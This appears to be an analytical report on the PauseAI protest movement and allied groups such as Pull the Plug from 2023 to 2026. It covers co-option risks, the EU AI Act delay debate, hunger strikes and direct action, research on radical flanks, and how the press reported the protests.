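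The commenter described two ways this might happen, both of which would leave the public thinking it had won. In the first, AI companies set up an organisation to regulate themselves, and governments give it a seat on the panel that decides which research may continue. The companies then block everyone else's research and carry on with their own. In the second, the companies obtain an exception in the treaty for "safety research" and use it to build the systems the treaty was supposed to prevent.

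The objection's historical example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created in 1887 to protect the public from railway companies. The railways may have used it to suppress competition instead. Historians still disagree about how far they did so, but the danger is plausible for AI. PauseAI wants an agency with the power to approve training runs, and the largest AI companies would have the technical staff to advise it and the strongest reasons to influence it.

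Other participants replied that even this outcome might be safer than an unregulated race, because fewer companies would compete. The first commenter answered that it could also entrench the AI companies or leave China as the sole leader, but he did not think the risk justified abandoning the campaign. One of his critics accepted that good rules might then be harder to pass, but saw this as a reason to watch for pitfalls rather than stop trying. Someone in the original chat had apparently preferred quiet diplomacy, which creates less public support that others could co-opt.

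A co-author of the post replied, accepting that a takeover was "a real threat" if PauseAI did nothing to prevent it, but distinguished an organised movement from a crowd such as Occupy Wall Street, which shared a complaint and had no clear demand. PauseAI plans to keep one demand that is hard to distort, avoid party politics, divide power between the centre and the chapters, and teach volunteers to recognise companies' tactics. It also wants policy organisations to search draft treaties for loopholes.

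A volunteer in Australia proposed guidelines for ethical investors that would consider companies' contributions to catastrophic risk. When an Australian director raised the idea at a meeting of national chapters, a representative with climate campaigning experience quickly warned that companies could exploit such guidelines to look responsible, and gave examples of greenwashing.

These precautions should make it harder to take over PauseAI itself. They are less useful against a government that responds to public fear by passing a weak law and declaring the problem solved. PauseAI can revoke a chapter's right to use its name, but it has no such control over whether the public supports a minister. Someone has to read the law closely to find the exception, and PauseAI leaves most of that work to professionals. The objection therefore supports having lobbyists alongside a movement more than it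 supports having no movement.

Lobbyists can be captured too. They may accept a weak rule so that officials will invite them back, and fewer people are watching when they accept it.

PauseAI also risks losing control of its message even when companies don't interfere. One supporter complained that PauseAI's speaker at the February 2026 march in London had not mentioned extinction. PauseAI UK deliberately talks about job losses and autonomous weapons as well, partly because these issues can lead people to consider the larger danger. It considers its name a safeguard because the name includes its main demand. In 2025, however, politicians and companies in Brussels began using the word "pause" to mean something else.

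### The other pause in Brussels

That June, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if technical standards were late. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported her comments under the phrase "Hitting the pause button". The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, became the first EU leader to request a formal delay, according to CEPA, a think tank. He said the rules were "confusing" without common standards.

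Cooley's *European CEOs Urge Brussels to Halt Landmark AI Act* records that business leaders then asked the Commission's president for a two-year pause of the Act. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, Mistral and ASML. Five months later PauseAI protested against ASML in Amsterdam. ASML wanted governments to pause rules for AI, while PauseAI wanted ASML to stop supplying companies that would not accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

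Companies had a serious argument for more time because many of the standards they would use to comply were still drafts, and some countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the law. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the EU's AI Office, insisted that the August 2025 deadline would stand. Margrethe Vestager, who had overseen the Act as a commissioner, warned that reopening it too soon would damage public trust.

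PauseAI's name was awkward for anyone defending the Act's timetable that summer. An MEP's assistant who saw "pause AI" in an email's subject line could easily have expected a request to delay the law. PauseAI's full statement is much clearer and asks for a pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, but a placard or headline may have room only for the name. In September 2025, PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from the statement because some readers thought it implied a short halt.

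The companies got much of the pause they wanted. The August 2025 deadline stood, but a year after the business leaders' letter, the Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties by sixteen months.

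## The case for direct action and wider coalitions

Some campaigners think officials and AI companies can too easily ignore lobbyists and authorised marches. They interrupt industry events, block office doors or go on hunger strike to make themselves harder to ignore. Others care less about tactics than about who takes part, and argue that a movement concerned only with extinction will stay small and should ally with people worried about jobs, art, surveillance or online abuse. Pull the Plug, which marched with PauseAI in London in February 2026, agrees with both groups.

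### Pull the Plug

Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had edited stories for films, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer. It launched in January 2026 and had about 300 members by October, most of them aged 20 to 40, Formosa Deportiva reported. Formosa Deportiva's article probably came from the Guardian, because Srednja.hr's Croatian report *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* contains the same facts and credits the Guardian.

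The group's main demand is legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations, which governments can usually ignore. In France's climate convention of 2019–20, for example, 150 citizens made 149 proposals, and the government dropped or weakened many of them. Pull the Plug wants the British government to commit to carrying out an assembly's decisions. Transformer doubts that assemblies would have much influence, given that Britain has not yet passed even basic AI regulation.

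Binding assemblies could also conflict with PauseAI's aims, because an assembly might choose faster development with compensation for artists instead of a pause. In February the organisers of the joint march asked the government for both binding assemblies and a global pause on research into the most advanced AI, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

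Pull the Plug's organisers say their funder works in the AI industry and wants to remain anonymous. This is awkward for a group that campaigns for public control of AI, because outsiders can't check whether the funder has an interest in the outcome.

In September 2026 a Pull the Plug activist climbed onto a chair at an AI conference in London, with speakers from OpenAI and Amazon on the programme. Her speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram. Kurir's *AI krade od ljudi* describes what appears to be the same protest, at an event held by the design software company Canva. The activist said that ordinary people were afraid of AI and had never had a vote on it. She mentioned a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but spent much of her speech on data centres and asked for a moratorium on new ones. Security guards removed her.

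A few weeks later, four members planned to interrupt an industry dinner at a London hotel, where an executive from the chip designer Nvidia was due to speak. Two of them unfurled a banner and shouted slogans while a third, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, filmed. Staff wrestled them out of the room. Emma, who had never taken direct action before, said she wanted to show other people that they were not powerless and could make technology executives "feel uncomfortable and get some answers".

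The activists got a video from the dinner but apparently no answers. Still, four people can interrupt a dinner, whereas PauseAI UK needed months of organising to get a few hundred people onto the street. The conference speech attracted about 500 times as many likes as the February march had marchers. Liking a post takes almost no effort, so the likes are evidence of reach rather than support, but the speech probably introduced Pull the Plug to far more people than its members could have reached with flyers.

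### The hunger strike outside Google DeepMind

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France, and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Dazed (2025) reported that Sheremet had left a master's degree in AI in Amsterdam before finishing his thesis. He had concluded that the main problem was companies racing to build AI as capable as people, and that he could not solve it with technical research.

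They were following the example of Guido Reichstadter, who had begun a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco a few days earlier. Reichstadter founded Stop AI, an American group that uses non-violent civil resistance and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. He asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop all work on the most advanced AI.

Trazzi made a smaller request, asking Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would release no more frontier models if the other leading laboratories also stopped (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). He hoped that enough similar statements would lead to a coordinated pause. PauseAI and its partners marched for almost the same promise five months later. The hunger strike was a drastic tactic, but its demand was moderate because Hassabis could have met it without interrupting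 any work.

Trazzi had gone more than three days without food when Thubron wrote about him. Trazzi said he stopped after about a week because of his health. Sheremet continued longer. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that Reichstadter ended his strike in San Francisco after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, and that neither DeepMind nor Anthropic responded.

By February 2026, Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle. This was close to what Trazzi wanted, but no known evidence links his answer to the hunger strike, and interviewers and other campaigners were also asking the heads of AI labs about a pause. The strike more clearly started Trazzi's career in organising. He went on to found Stop The AI Race, which organised the Paris march of November 2026 with PauseAI's French chapter.

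Activists in San Francisco have continued to use both tactics. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, and is thought to be the first anti-AI protester imprisoned for direct action. In early December Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a new hunger strike outside Anthropic. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) pointed to a gap between the urgency of the movement's warnings and its members' openness to drastic measures.

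Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She has put her degree on hold and cries about the threat several times a week, but her activism consists of leaflets, talks, media campaigns and protests. That gap does need explaining, because someone who fears a catastrophe that soon might be expected to do more. However, blocking a door is the better choice only if it makes a pause more likely, and the size of the danger does not show whether it will.

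### Why campaigners want a wider coalition

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests about a future superintelligence "can only rally so many people", especially when they ask only for a promise to pause if everyone else does. It says public anger at unaccountable AI billionaires is much broader. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* complains that almost no major AI safety organisation has tried to build coalitions, and that PauseAI was until recently the only exception its author knew of.

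Campaigns against data centres show how many people a more immediate grievance can attract. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity best known for defending green belt land, says its list of supporters grew from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland. That is about 13 times Pull the Plug's membership. In November 2026, more than 100 groups took part in two days of protests in several European countries, asking governments to delay or stop new data centres, according to Gândul's *Un centru de date AI aflat în construcție în Amsterdam*.

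Many campaigners compare AI with climate change. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the climate movement with linking distant dangers to harms that people already notice, such as traffic pollution. Autonomous weapons might provide a similar link for AI. In its account of the February march, Transformer reported that unpublished research by Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest movements, found these weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

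PauseAI's leaders partly agree. Da Rui and Fournes think movements usually grow better when people defend their own interests than when they act for others, such as future generations. They expect more people to join once AI safety seems to affect their own interests. This is why PauseAI ran a campaign about jobs, which it used to introduce people to the larger danger.

The groups may still want different policies. A pause in training more powerful models would leave existing image generators running, so an illustrator who has lost work to them would gain little. A moratorium on data centres would help villagers and slow AI development, but companies could build elsewhere. Campaigners can march together despite these differences, but they would need to settle them before agreeing on a law.

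### What the February marchers wanted

The London march of February 2026 was the first serious test of a wider coalition, and drew about 300 people by most estimates. PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised it with several other groups, including Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on large technology companies to pay for mental health services. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* (2026) also lists Black Sox, which campaigns for global equity for Africa and the Global South.

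In his speech, Tom Stoneham, a philosophy professor from York, compared the electricity that planned data centres have requested with Britain's peak demand. Fournes told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. An Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer on the march was most worried about warfare and surveillance, but when a passer-by asked about her fears, she talked about data centres because they were easier to explain.

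A less satisfied participant wrote *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026). He believes that superintelligence would kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI. He estimated that half the placards carried PauseAI's messages and a third carried Pull the Plug's. He thought most of the speeches were poor and the mood was general left-wing hostility to big technology companies. He particularly disliked a chant telling chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement. He said he might attend another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised jointly with a group he disliked.

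PauseAI UK considers the march a great success in bringing together two historically opposed camps, and estimated that it and Pull the Plug had equal numbers there. A commenter on the participant's post guessed, based on online registrations and what he saw on the day, that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. Both figures are rough, but if the commenter was right, PauseAI brought only about 75 of the 300 marchers and gained a much larger audience by sharing the event.

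PauseAI's British chapter also drew hundreds of people in November, Yeni Şafak reported, apparently without partners, so size alone does not prove that PauseAI needs them. The coalition or the summer's news about AI may have helped PauseAI reach that size.

### Three accounts of the assembly

After the February march, people gathered in a church hall in Bloomsbury for what the organisers called an assembly. Assemble, a group that campaigns for such meetings, ran it. Da Rui and Fournes cite it as evidence that the coalition worked for PauseAI. They say people who had come because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord".

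Another attendee denied this in a comment on their post. He said nobody converged on anything and doubted that anyone changed their mind. According to him, people shared their concerns at tables of about eight, then one person from each table summarised them for the room. Extinction appeared on several lists because some participants already believed in the danger. Before the march began, the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause.

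*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* largely supports him. At its author's table, three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. Everyone at another table reportedly wanted to be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. The closing summary mentioned extinction first, then many other concerns. The author, a friend of da Rui, showed her the post before publishing it.

Real Media describes a third result, a strategy for action and movement-building that Pull the Plug would promote in the following months. This does not support the claim that the assembly converged on a pause either. Some tables may have discussed a pause favourably without either critic hearing them, but nobody appears to have published a vote or a written conclusion. Both critics took part in the assembly, and their accounts agree with each other and are more detailed than PauseAI's, so the claim is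 probably wrong.

The assembly is also weak evidence of what the wider public would decide, because everyone there had chosen to spend a Saturday protesting or talking about AI. A real citizens' assembly selects its members to resemble the population.

### The risk of drift

PauseAI's leaders see a major danger in new members or allies gradually changing what the movement stands for. They watch for chapters whose messages depart from the common positions and for supporters who start calling themselves opponents of technology. Chapters must follow shared guidance on messages and pass important press enquiries to the central team. A founding director of PauseAI Australia said his chapter tries to bring conversations about data centres back to extinction.

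These safeguards cover PauseAI's own chapters but not its allies. Da Rui and Fournes say the movement should explicitly avoid associating itself with general anti-AI feeling, but in February their British colleagues marched beside placards that simply cursed AI. A commenter recalled a long debate afterwards in PauseAI UK's online chat about whether "techbro" was a useful word, in which opponents of the word seemed to win.

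*What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* includes a harsher judgement from a critic who accuses PauseAI of imitating the climate movement without understanding it. He argues that scientists have reached no consensus on AI comparable to the one on climate change, so a blockade about extinction would only make protesters look like caricatures of doomsayers. He also objects to uniting all opponents of AI. His point about consensus is fair, but it applies less to data centres and job losses, which the public can already see, and this is one reason to build the wider coalition he dislikes.

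A full-time PauseAI volunteer defended the February march, saying it was meant for the general public, journalists and politicians rather than people already worried about superintelligence. He thought sharing the event with other groups had attracted more people without weakening the message much, and that people who fear losing power to machines could come to worry about extinction. A commenter from the French organisation CeSIA added that a public movement about AI is unavoidable. If PauseAI does not lead it, he expects another group to build one around jobs, copyright or some other risk.

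The experiment with Belgian politicians suggests that a mixed message weakens a protest. PauseAI could partly avoid this by working with others on separate events, or by agreeing on one demand for a joint march and choosing speakers who will support it.

### Why PauseAI refuses disruption

Fournes calls direct action "extremely counterproductive". He expects disruption to provoke "an immune response" from society and to give AI companies a chance to portray all their opponents as criminals. PauseAI told participants on its event page that the February march would be non-violent.

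PauseAI prefers authorised protests, but it is stricter about non-violence. Every member signs a code of conduct. Da Rui and Fournes call non-violence a "hard principle" and say PauseAI will publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence, and will not ally with them or with groups whose tactics would undermine its longer-term aims. They think the movement could recover from an association with violence only if it acted quickly, and they acknowledge that an opponent might stage an attack to discredit it.

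The attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026 showed why they worry. Goldman reported that PauseAI and Stop AI both denied that the suspect had ever been a member, but the attack still renewed scrutiny of Stop AI's earlier protests at OpenAI. Mauro Lubrano, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, expects anti-AI violence to become more prominent and thinks it could attract more people if governments ignore demands for accountability and democratic control.

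Supporters of direct action can accept PauseAI's ban on violence while rejecting its preference for authorised protests, because interrupting a dinner is not violence. They can also use Lubrano's warning to argue for disruption, since disruption gives angry people something to do that does not hurt anyone. Climate protesters who glued themselves to roads angered drivers with no power over oil companies, while Pull the Plug inconvenienced people at industry events. Fournes's prediction of a public backlash is therefore less convincing for a hotel dinner than for a blocked road.

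Even a large coalition can keep its distance from illegal protests. During the data centre protests of November 2026, members of the Dutch group Geef Tegengas climbed the fence of a Microsoft site in Amsterdam, sprayed graffiti and clashed with police, who reported that one officer was slightly injured. The coalition behind the wider protests, which includes branches of Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, said it had not instigated or promoted direct action there.

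### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

Researchers call the most disruptive part of a movement its radical flank. It can help moderate groups by making them look reasonable by comparison, or harm them by making the whole cause look extreme. In an early study, *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights groups grew as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s, which suggests the radical flank helped. But donors may also have given because the whole movement was gaining attention.

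Experiments can separate these explanations better. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied how radical the other group was. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as damaging property. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

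The best-known European test followed a protest by Just Stop Oil, a British climate group whose members climbed gantries above the M25 motorway around London in November 2022 and stopped traffic over several days. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson, Cathy Rogers and James Ozden surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth. But the change was small and the study had no comparison group, so other events that month could have contributed.

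In *Increase in Concerns about Climate Change Following Climate Strikes and Civil Disobedience in Germany* (2024), Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl compared people interviewed shortly before and after climate protests, including marches and civil disobedience. Concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher afterwards on average, and they found no clear sign that it fell in any population group.

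Disruptive groups often lose public support themselves. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people supported movements less when protesters blocked roads or vandalised property. This is compatible with the other results, because disruption can reduce support for the group responsible while increasing support for a moderate one.

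Armed groups, by contrast, do not seem to help non-violent campaigns. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They found no benefit from armed groups fighting for the same cause at the same time, and fewer people joined the campaigns that had them. Most of these campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or gain independence, so they are only distantly comparable to AI protests, but the findings give some support to PauseAI's strict rule against violence.

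The climate results may not transfer well to AI. Friends of the Earth had existed in Britain for half a century, and half the people surveyed already supported the group. Most people have probably never heard of PauseAI, so they may not know of a moderate group to compare with Pull the Plug. They could also confuse the two, especially after seeing them march together, and PauseAI might then share the blame for a disruption without gaining from the contrast.

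These studies also measured public opinion, whereas PauseAI needs governments to agree on a treaty. If a disruption at a dinner raised support for PauseAI by as much as the motorway protest raised support for Friends of the Earth, the gain would be two or three percentage points, which few politicians would notice. Still, the evidence gives PauseAI more reason to avoid disruptive protest than to fear non-violent disruption by others, provided the public can tell the groups apart.

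## How the press reported the protests

Most people learn about AI protests from the news, so reporters largely decide whether the public knows that PauseAI wants a treaty and Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies. PauseAI UK thinks the media find its protests more interesting because many of its members had never campaigned before. It also tries to sound more measured than a typical advocacy group.

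### Ten articles from 2023 to 2026

The table below compares ten articles. Five are from outlets already mentioned, and the other five are more varied. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) covers the small London protest before the Seoul summit. Al Jazeera's *مظاهرات ضد غوغل بسبب الذكاء الاصطناعي* retells in Arabic a Business Insider report on the mock trial of Google DeepMind. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026), published in the conservative British magazine The Spectator, mocks the February march. Yeni Akit's *Londra'da yapay zekâ protestosu*, from Turkey, and Albeu's *Protestë në Londër për frenimin e IA-së së avancuar*, from Albania, cover the London march of November 2026.

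| Article | Protesters in the headline | Demand | Response from an expert, official or company | Size of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatsenkova, Euronews, June 2023 | "This activist group" | Correct: a summit and a moratorium | None, but repeats critics' public remarks | Nearly 300 members, without comment |
| ReadWrite, May 2024 | "Protestors" | Partly correct: a pause by companies, no treaty | None | "20 or so", without comment |
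| Jones, Westminster Extra, February 2025 | "Campaigners" | Correct: a treaty to pause AI | None | Around 20, without comment |
| Al Jazeera, July 2025 | "Demonstrations against Google" | Correct: Google should keep its promises on testing | Google DeepMind | Not mentioned |
| MLex, March 2026 | "Protesters", in MLex's summary | Correct: citizens' assemblies and a global pause | None | Not in MLex's summary |
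| Transformer, March 2026 | "A nascent AI protest coalition" | Partly correct: a pause, but not the promise sought from company heads | None | "Tiny" beside other London protests, but growing |
| Evans, The Spectator, April 2026 | "An anti-AI march" | Incomplete: regulation, no pause | None | 100 activists |
| A News, November 2026 | "London protest" | Partly correct: regulation in the headline, a halt lower down | None | "Hundreds", without comment |
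| Yeni Akit, November 2026 | "AI protest in London" | Incomplete: stricter rules, no pause | None, but cites a parliamentary committee | "Hundreds", without comment |
| Albeu, November 2026 | "Protest in London" | Correct: a temporary halt | None, but cites a UN panel | "Hundreds", without comment |

These articles are not a random sample, so they can show a pattern but not how common it is. Most of the headlines use neutral words for the protesters, and half of the articles state the demand correctly. Hardly any reporters asked the other side for a reply. The exception is the report on Google DeepMind, where the protesters had accused one company of breaking a specific promise and a spokesperson could answer them.

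### How a pause became tighter regulation

In November 2026 PauseAI UK organised a march to demand a halt to the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A News put "stricter AI regulation" in its headline and explained the demand for a halt later in the article. Yeni Şafak opened with the demand for a pause. Yeni Akit reported only a demand for stricter rules on developing and using AI. The EU could claim to have introduced such rules already.

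The marchers contributed to this. Yeni Akit took one of its examples from a placard with the slogan that it was not too late to regulate. Evans heard the same slogan in February, when the woman leading the march repeated it until everyone joined in. The slogan is catchy because it rhymes in English, but a reporter who quotes it will write about regulation rather than a conditional moratorium.

PauseAI UK relies on its name to keep its main demand in press reports. This works less well abroad. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, for example, printed "Pause AI" in English, and many Turkish readers won't know what it means. Evans did not name any of the organisers, so his readers did not even see the name.

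Reporters covering the joint march in February had several demands to choose from, including binding citizens' assemblies and a pause in principle. *London*, an article in Rote Fahne News, the online paper of a small German communist party, used Pull the Plug's name as a slogan in its headline and reported that marchers wanted to stop the "applications" of AI. PauseAI, however, has always said that people could continue using existing models.

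One marcher wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* that he would feel better about attending if journalists presented the march as about extinction, and sad if they made it about billionaire technology executives. He found the South West Londoner's report "surprisingly positive" and MIT Technology Review's "mixed".

His hopes were only partly met. Transformer covered extinction alongside artists' livelihoods, data centres and corporate power, while Rote Fahne News focused on jobs, surveillance and military uses. The three marchers Anadolu interviewed in November stayed closer to PauseAI's message, perhaps because reporters can identify the main concern more easily when a protest has a single organiser.

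PauseAI's press releases also influence the coverage. In February, PauseAI called its London march the largest ever protest "focused specifically on AI as concerns over the new technology grow". A News later described the November march in the same words, but without the claim about size. Such copying can at least help newspapers report the protesters' demands accurately.

### Whether small protests got unusual attention

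Early coverage offers some evidence that PauseAI's protests attracted more attention than their size would predict. Politico covered the first one in Brussels in May 2023 under the headline "The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels". No formal headcount is known to have been published, but the article's web address seems to preserve an earlier headline joking that there were five protesters. Later that year, Morgan Meaker profiled the movement for Wired in *Meet the AI Protest Group Campaigning Against Human Extinction*.

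A year later, Wired and TIME covered protests that included about twenty people in London. Gordon, writing in TIME, could present the event as international because volunteers were also protesting in other countries. The summary of her article gives the number of countries as thirteen but doesn't give the number of protesters. A day later, PauseAI claimed 14 cities in 12 countries in a post that ReadWrite reproduced. The difference is small, and one of the country totals may have been the number planned.

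Other small protests seem to have received less attention. The London protest of February 2025 was about as large as the one in May 2024, but the known report, by Jones, appeared in a local newspaper. Protests that reporters ignored are harder to find later, so the surviving articles probably make PauseAI look more newsworthy than it was.

Press coverage did not grow in proportion to the crowds. Wired and TIME covered the London protest of May 2024, which drew twenty people. The February 2026 march drew 300, and PauseAI UK named MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered it. That is good coverage for a march of that size. No BBC report of the march is known, and PauseAI UK would probably have mentioned one.

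The march also competed with other news for coverage. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and OpenAI replaced it as the supplier of AI for classified systems. A full-time PauseAI volunteer, commenting on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, thought this and the war in Iran had diluted the coverage. Transformer's reporter expected every marcher to bring up the dispute, but those asked about it had not been following it. The dispute may also have helped PauseAI's argument, because it gave Rote Fahne News a reason to take the marchers' fears more seriously.

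In November, the news agency Anadolu's interviews with Chris, Josh and Alastair appeared in English in Yeni Şafak, in Albanian in Albeu, and in Arabic in Egypt's Sada El-Balad, as *البشرية ستنقرض.. مظاهرات في لندن تطالب بوقف تطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Arabic headline begins "Humanity will become extinct". These articles brought the marchers' views to new readers, but counting them separately would exaggerate how many newsrooms sent someone to the march.

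PauseAI can also make news without a crowd, as when TIME first reported an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive. Testing the claim about small protests fairly would require comparing PauseAI with equally small groups protesting about other issues, and nobody appears to have done this. For now, novelty is probably the best explanation for the early attention. Few people had seen a protest against human extinction by AI, so one was worth an article even if only five people came.

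### From curiosity to seriousness

In June 2023, Euronews asked in a headline whether AI could lead to extinction and answered, "This activist group believes so". In a picture caption, it asked whether AI might be humanity's Trojan horse. Khatsenkova's article explained the group's demand fairly, but the presentation encouraged readers to be curious about people with an unusual belief. Politico was less polite, calling the protesters a "rag-tag group".

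By November 2026, the same belief could appear in an ordinary news report. Yeni Şafak described the march as coming after the July break-in at Hugging Face and a warning from a UN scientific panel that safeguards could not keep up with advances in AI. Chris twice admitted that his fears sounded like science fiction, but the article did not portray him as eccentric.

Events in AI, such as the break-in and Coxon's warning, probably explain more of this change than the protests do.

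But the change was uneven. London's local papers reported the protests respectfully from the start. By May 2024, Wired had moved on from introducing the movement to covering its disagreements over tactics, in *Protesters Are Fighting to Stop AI, but They're Split on How to Do It*. ReadWrite repeated Wired's account of PauseAI's online discussions. Someone had asked there whether sit-ins would be too disruptive, and a member answered, "Probably not." The movement's leaders said they were not considering sit-ins.

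The most hostile article, by Evans, appeared in April 2026. He compared the marchers to cavemen howling at an eclipse and ended by writing that most of them "can't wait to die". He remembered experts in the 1970s predicting that the silicon chip would leave almost everyone in Britain idle by 1999, and argued that new technology creates more work than it destroys. This is a reasonable warning about predictions of mass unemployment, but it is not a response to PauseAI's main fear, which is that people will lose control of AI whether or not they have jobs.

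Evans also wrote that the march held up three lanes of traffic near Euston Road and trapped an ambulance with its siren on for a few minutes. Transformer mentioned only a brief stop to the traffic. The disruption could hurt PauseAI, because experiments on other movements have found that blocking roads reduces support for the protesters, and hostile readers tend to remember details like a delayed ambulance.

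More serious coverage was not always more critical. In 2023 Khatsenkova wrote that some people thought AI was too undeveloped to threaten humanity's existence, and that biased or incorrect answers were a bigger problem. In 2026 Chris told Anadolu that "strong superintelligence" might be only one or two years away, and Yeni Şafak printed this without a reply from anyone who disagreed. An AI researcher could have explained how widely experts differ on that date. Without that context, readers learned little from the respectful coverage about whether the marchers were right.

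### Placards in stories about AI

Photographs of placards could put PauseAI's message in articles about AI in general. PauseAI makes this easy for reporters. Its February press release linked to photographs and videos, and ReadWrite had used an image from PauseAI UK's X account in 2024.

An October 2026 article in Huck covers opposition to AI among scientists, artists and housing campaigners, and includes two photographs credited to PauseAI UK and Eleventh Hour Photography. One shows a "Wheel of P(doom)" with segments including "Everyone Dies", "AI Dictatorship" and "We're OK". P(doom) is campaigners' shorthand for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The other photograph shows protesters holding signs such as "Off Switch Now!" and "If You Can't Steer Don't Race".

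These photographs show fear and a wish to stop, but not the call for a treaty or the conditions for ending a pause. The article's main photograph shows a different grievance, with a sign reading "Water for Humans NOT AI!" Readers learn PauseAI's demand from the text, which describes it as a halt to developing artificial general intelligence until effective regulation is in place. This is close to PauseAI's actual demand, which is a pause until developers can make the technology safe, but a government could pass effective regulation before anyone knows how to do that.

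Huck is also an imperfect test because it interviewed a PauseAI volunteer, so the movement would have appeared in the article even without the photographs. Stronger evidence would be a story about a new model or a company's profits, illustrated with a pro-pause placard. PauseAI UK plans to get into such stories more directly. After a serious AI incident, its volunteers would contact every major British newspaper and ask journalists to mention a global pause agreement.

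### Reports in French and Spanish

French headlines kept closer to PauseAI's demand than the London headlines about regulation. In 2024, La Tribune called the protesters "les inquiets de l'intelligence artificielle" (people worried about artificial intelligence). Before the Paris march of November 2026, Clubic described it in a headline as a march to stop the AI race. Afterwards, Argentina's La Nación reported in its headline that demonstrators were asking Trump and Xi for a treaty.

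The march may explain this more than the language does. In Paris, the organisers addressed one demand to two presidents, and the marchers walked from one country's embassy towards the other's, so a reporter could hardly describe the route without explaining the treaty. In London, the marchers went to Downing Street, where people protest about many different issues, and some carried signs in favour of regulation.

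This comparison leaves out Dutch and Belgian newspapers. Their coverage could differ, since PauseAI began in the Netherlands and reporters there may know its founder and his demands better.

### Brussels and London, five days apart

PauseAI and its British chapter, PauseAI UK, wrote the known accounts of the Brussels demonstration of 23 February 2026. Belgian or EU outlets may also have covered it, but PauseAI UK named none, although it named three publications that reported the London march.

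Even PauseAI gave the politicians more prominence than the protesters. The headline of its article was about MEPs acknowledging catastrophic risks, and the article opened with Stuart Russell's warning to them inside the Parliament. This was sensible for a movement that wants to look respectable, because a famous professor addressing legislators is more impressive than a hundred volunteers in a square.

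The London march was easier to turn into a news story than the Brussels protest. The crowd was about three times as large, PauseAI could call the march a record, and the route passed the offices of companies whose products most readers had used. The Brussels protesters had a more important audience for a treaty, but they were asking the EU to open negotiations, and that demand was harder to show in a photograph than a crowd outside Google's offices.

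## How officials and companies responded

MEPs, British parliamentarians and members of the German Bundestag have given PauseAI their time, and some have repeated its warnings or signed its letters. But no government appears to have changed a law or rule at its request. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. This brought them closer to the protesters' position, though there is no known evidence that the protests persuaded them.

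### The conference in the European Parliament

On 23 February 2026, a few hours before the demonstration on Place du Luxembourg, PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament. Ondřej Kolář, a centre-right Czech MEP, hosted it. According to da Rui and Fournes, eight of Parliament's 720 members attended, along with aides and journalists, and the panellists came from four political families.

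In his keynote, Stuart Russell said the race to build superintelligence was leading to a loss of human control and might go down as "the biggest moral failure of government that ever occurred", according to PauseAI. He also said most experts put the chance of extinction at between 10 and 50 per cent if companies succeeded in building superintelligence. That overstates the agreement among specialists, who disagree even on whether extinction is plausible.

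Fournes then asked the MEPs to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. He called the AI Act important, but said legislators had not designed it to deal with the existential risk from the race to build superintelligence.

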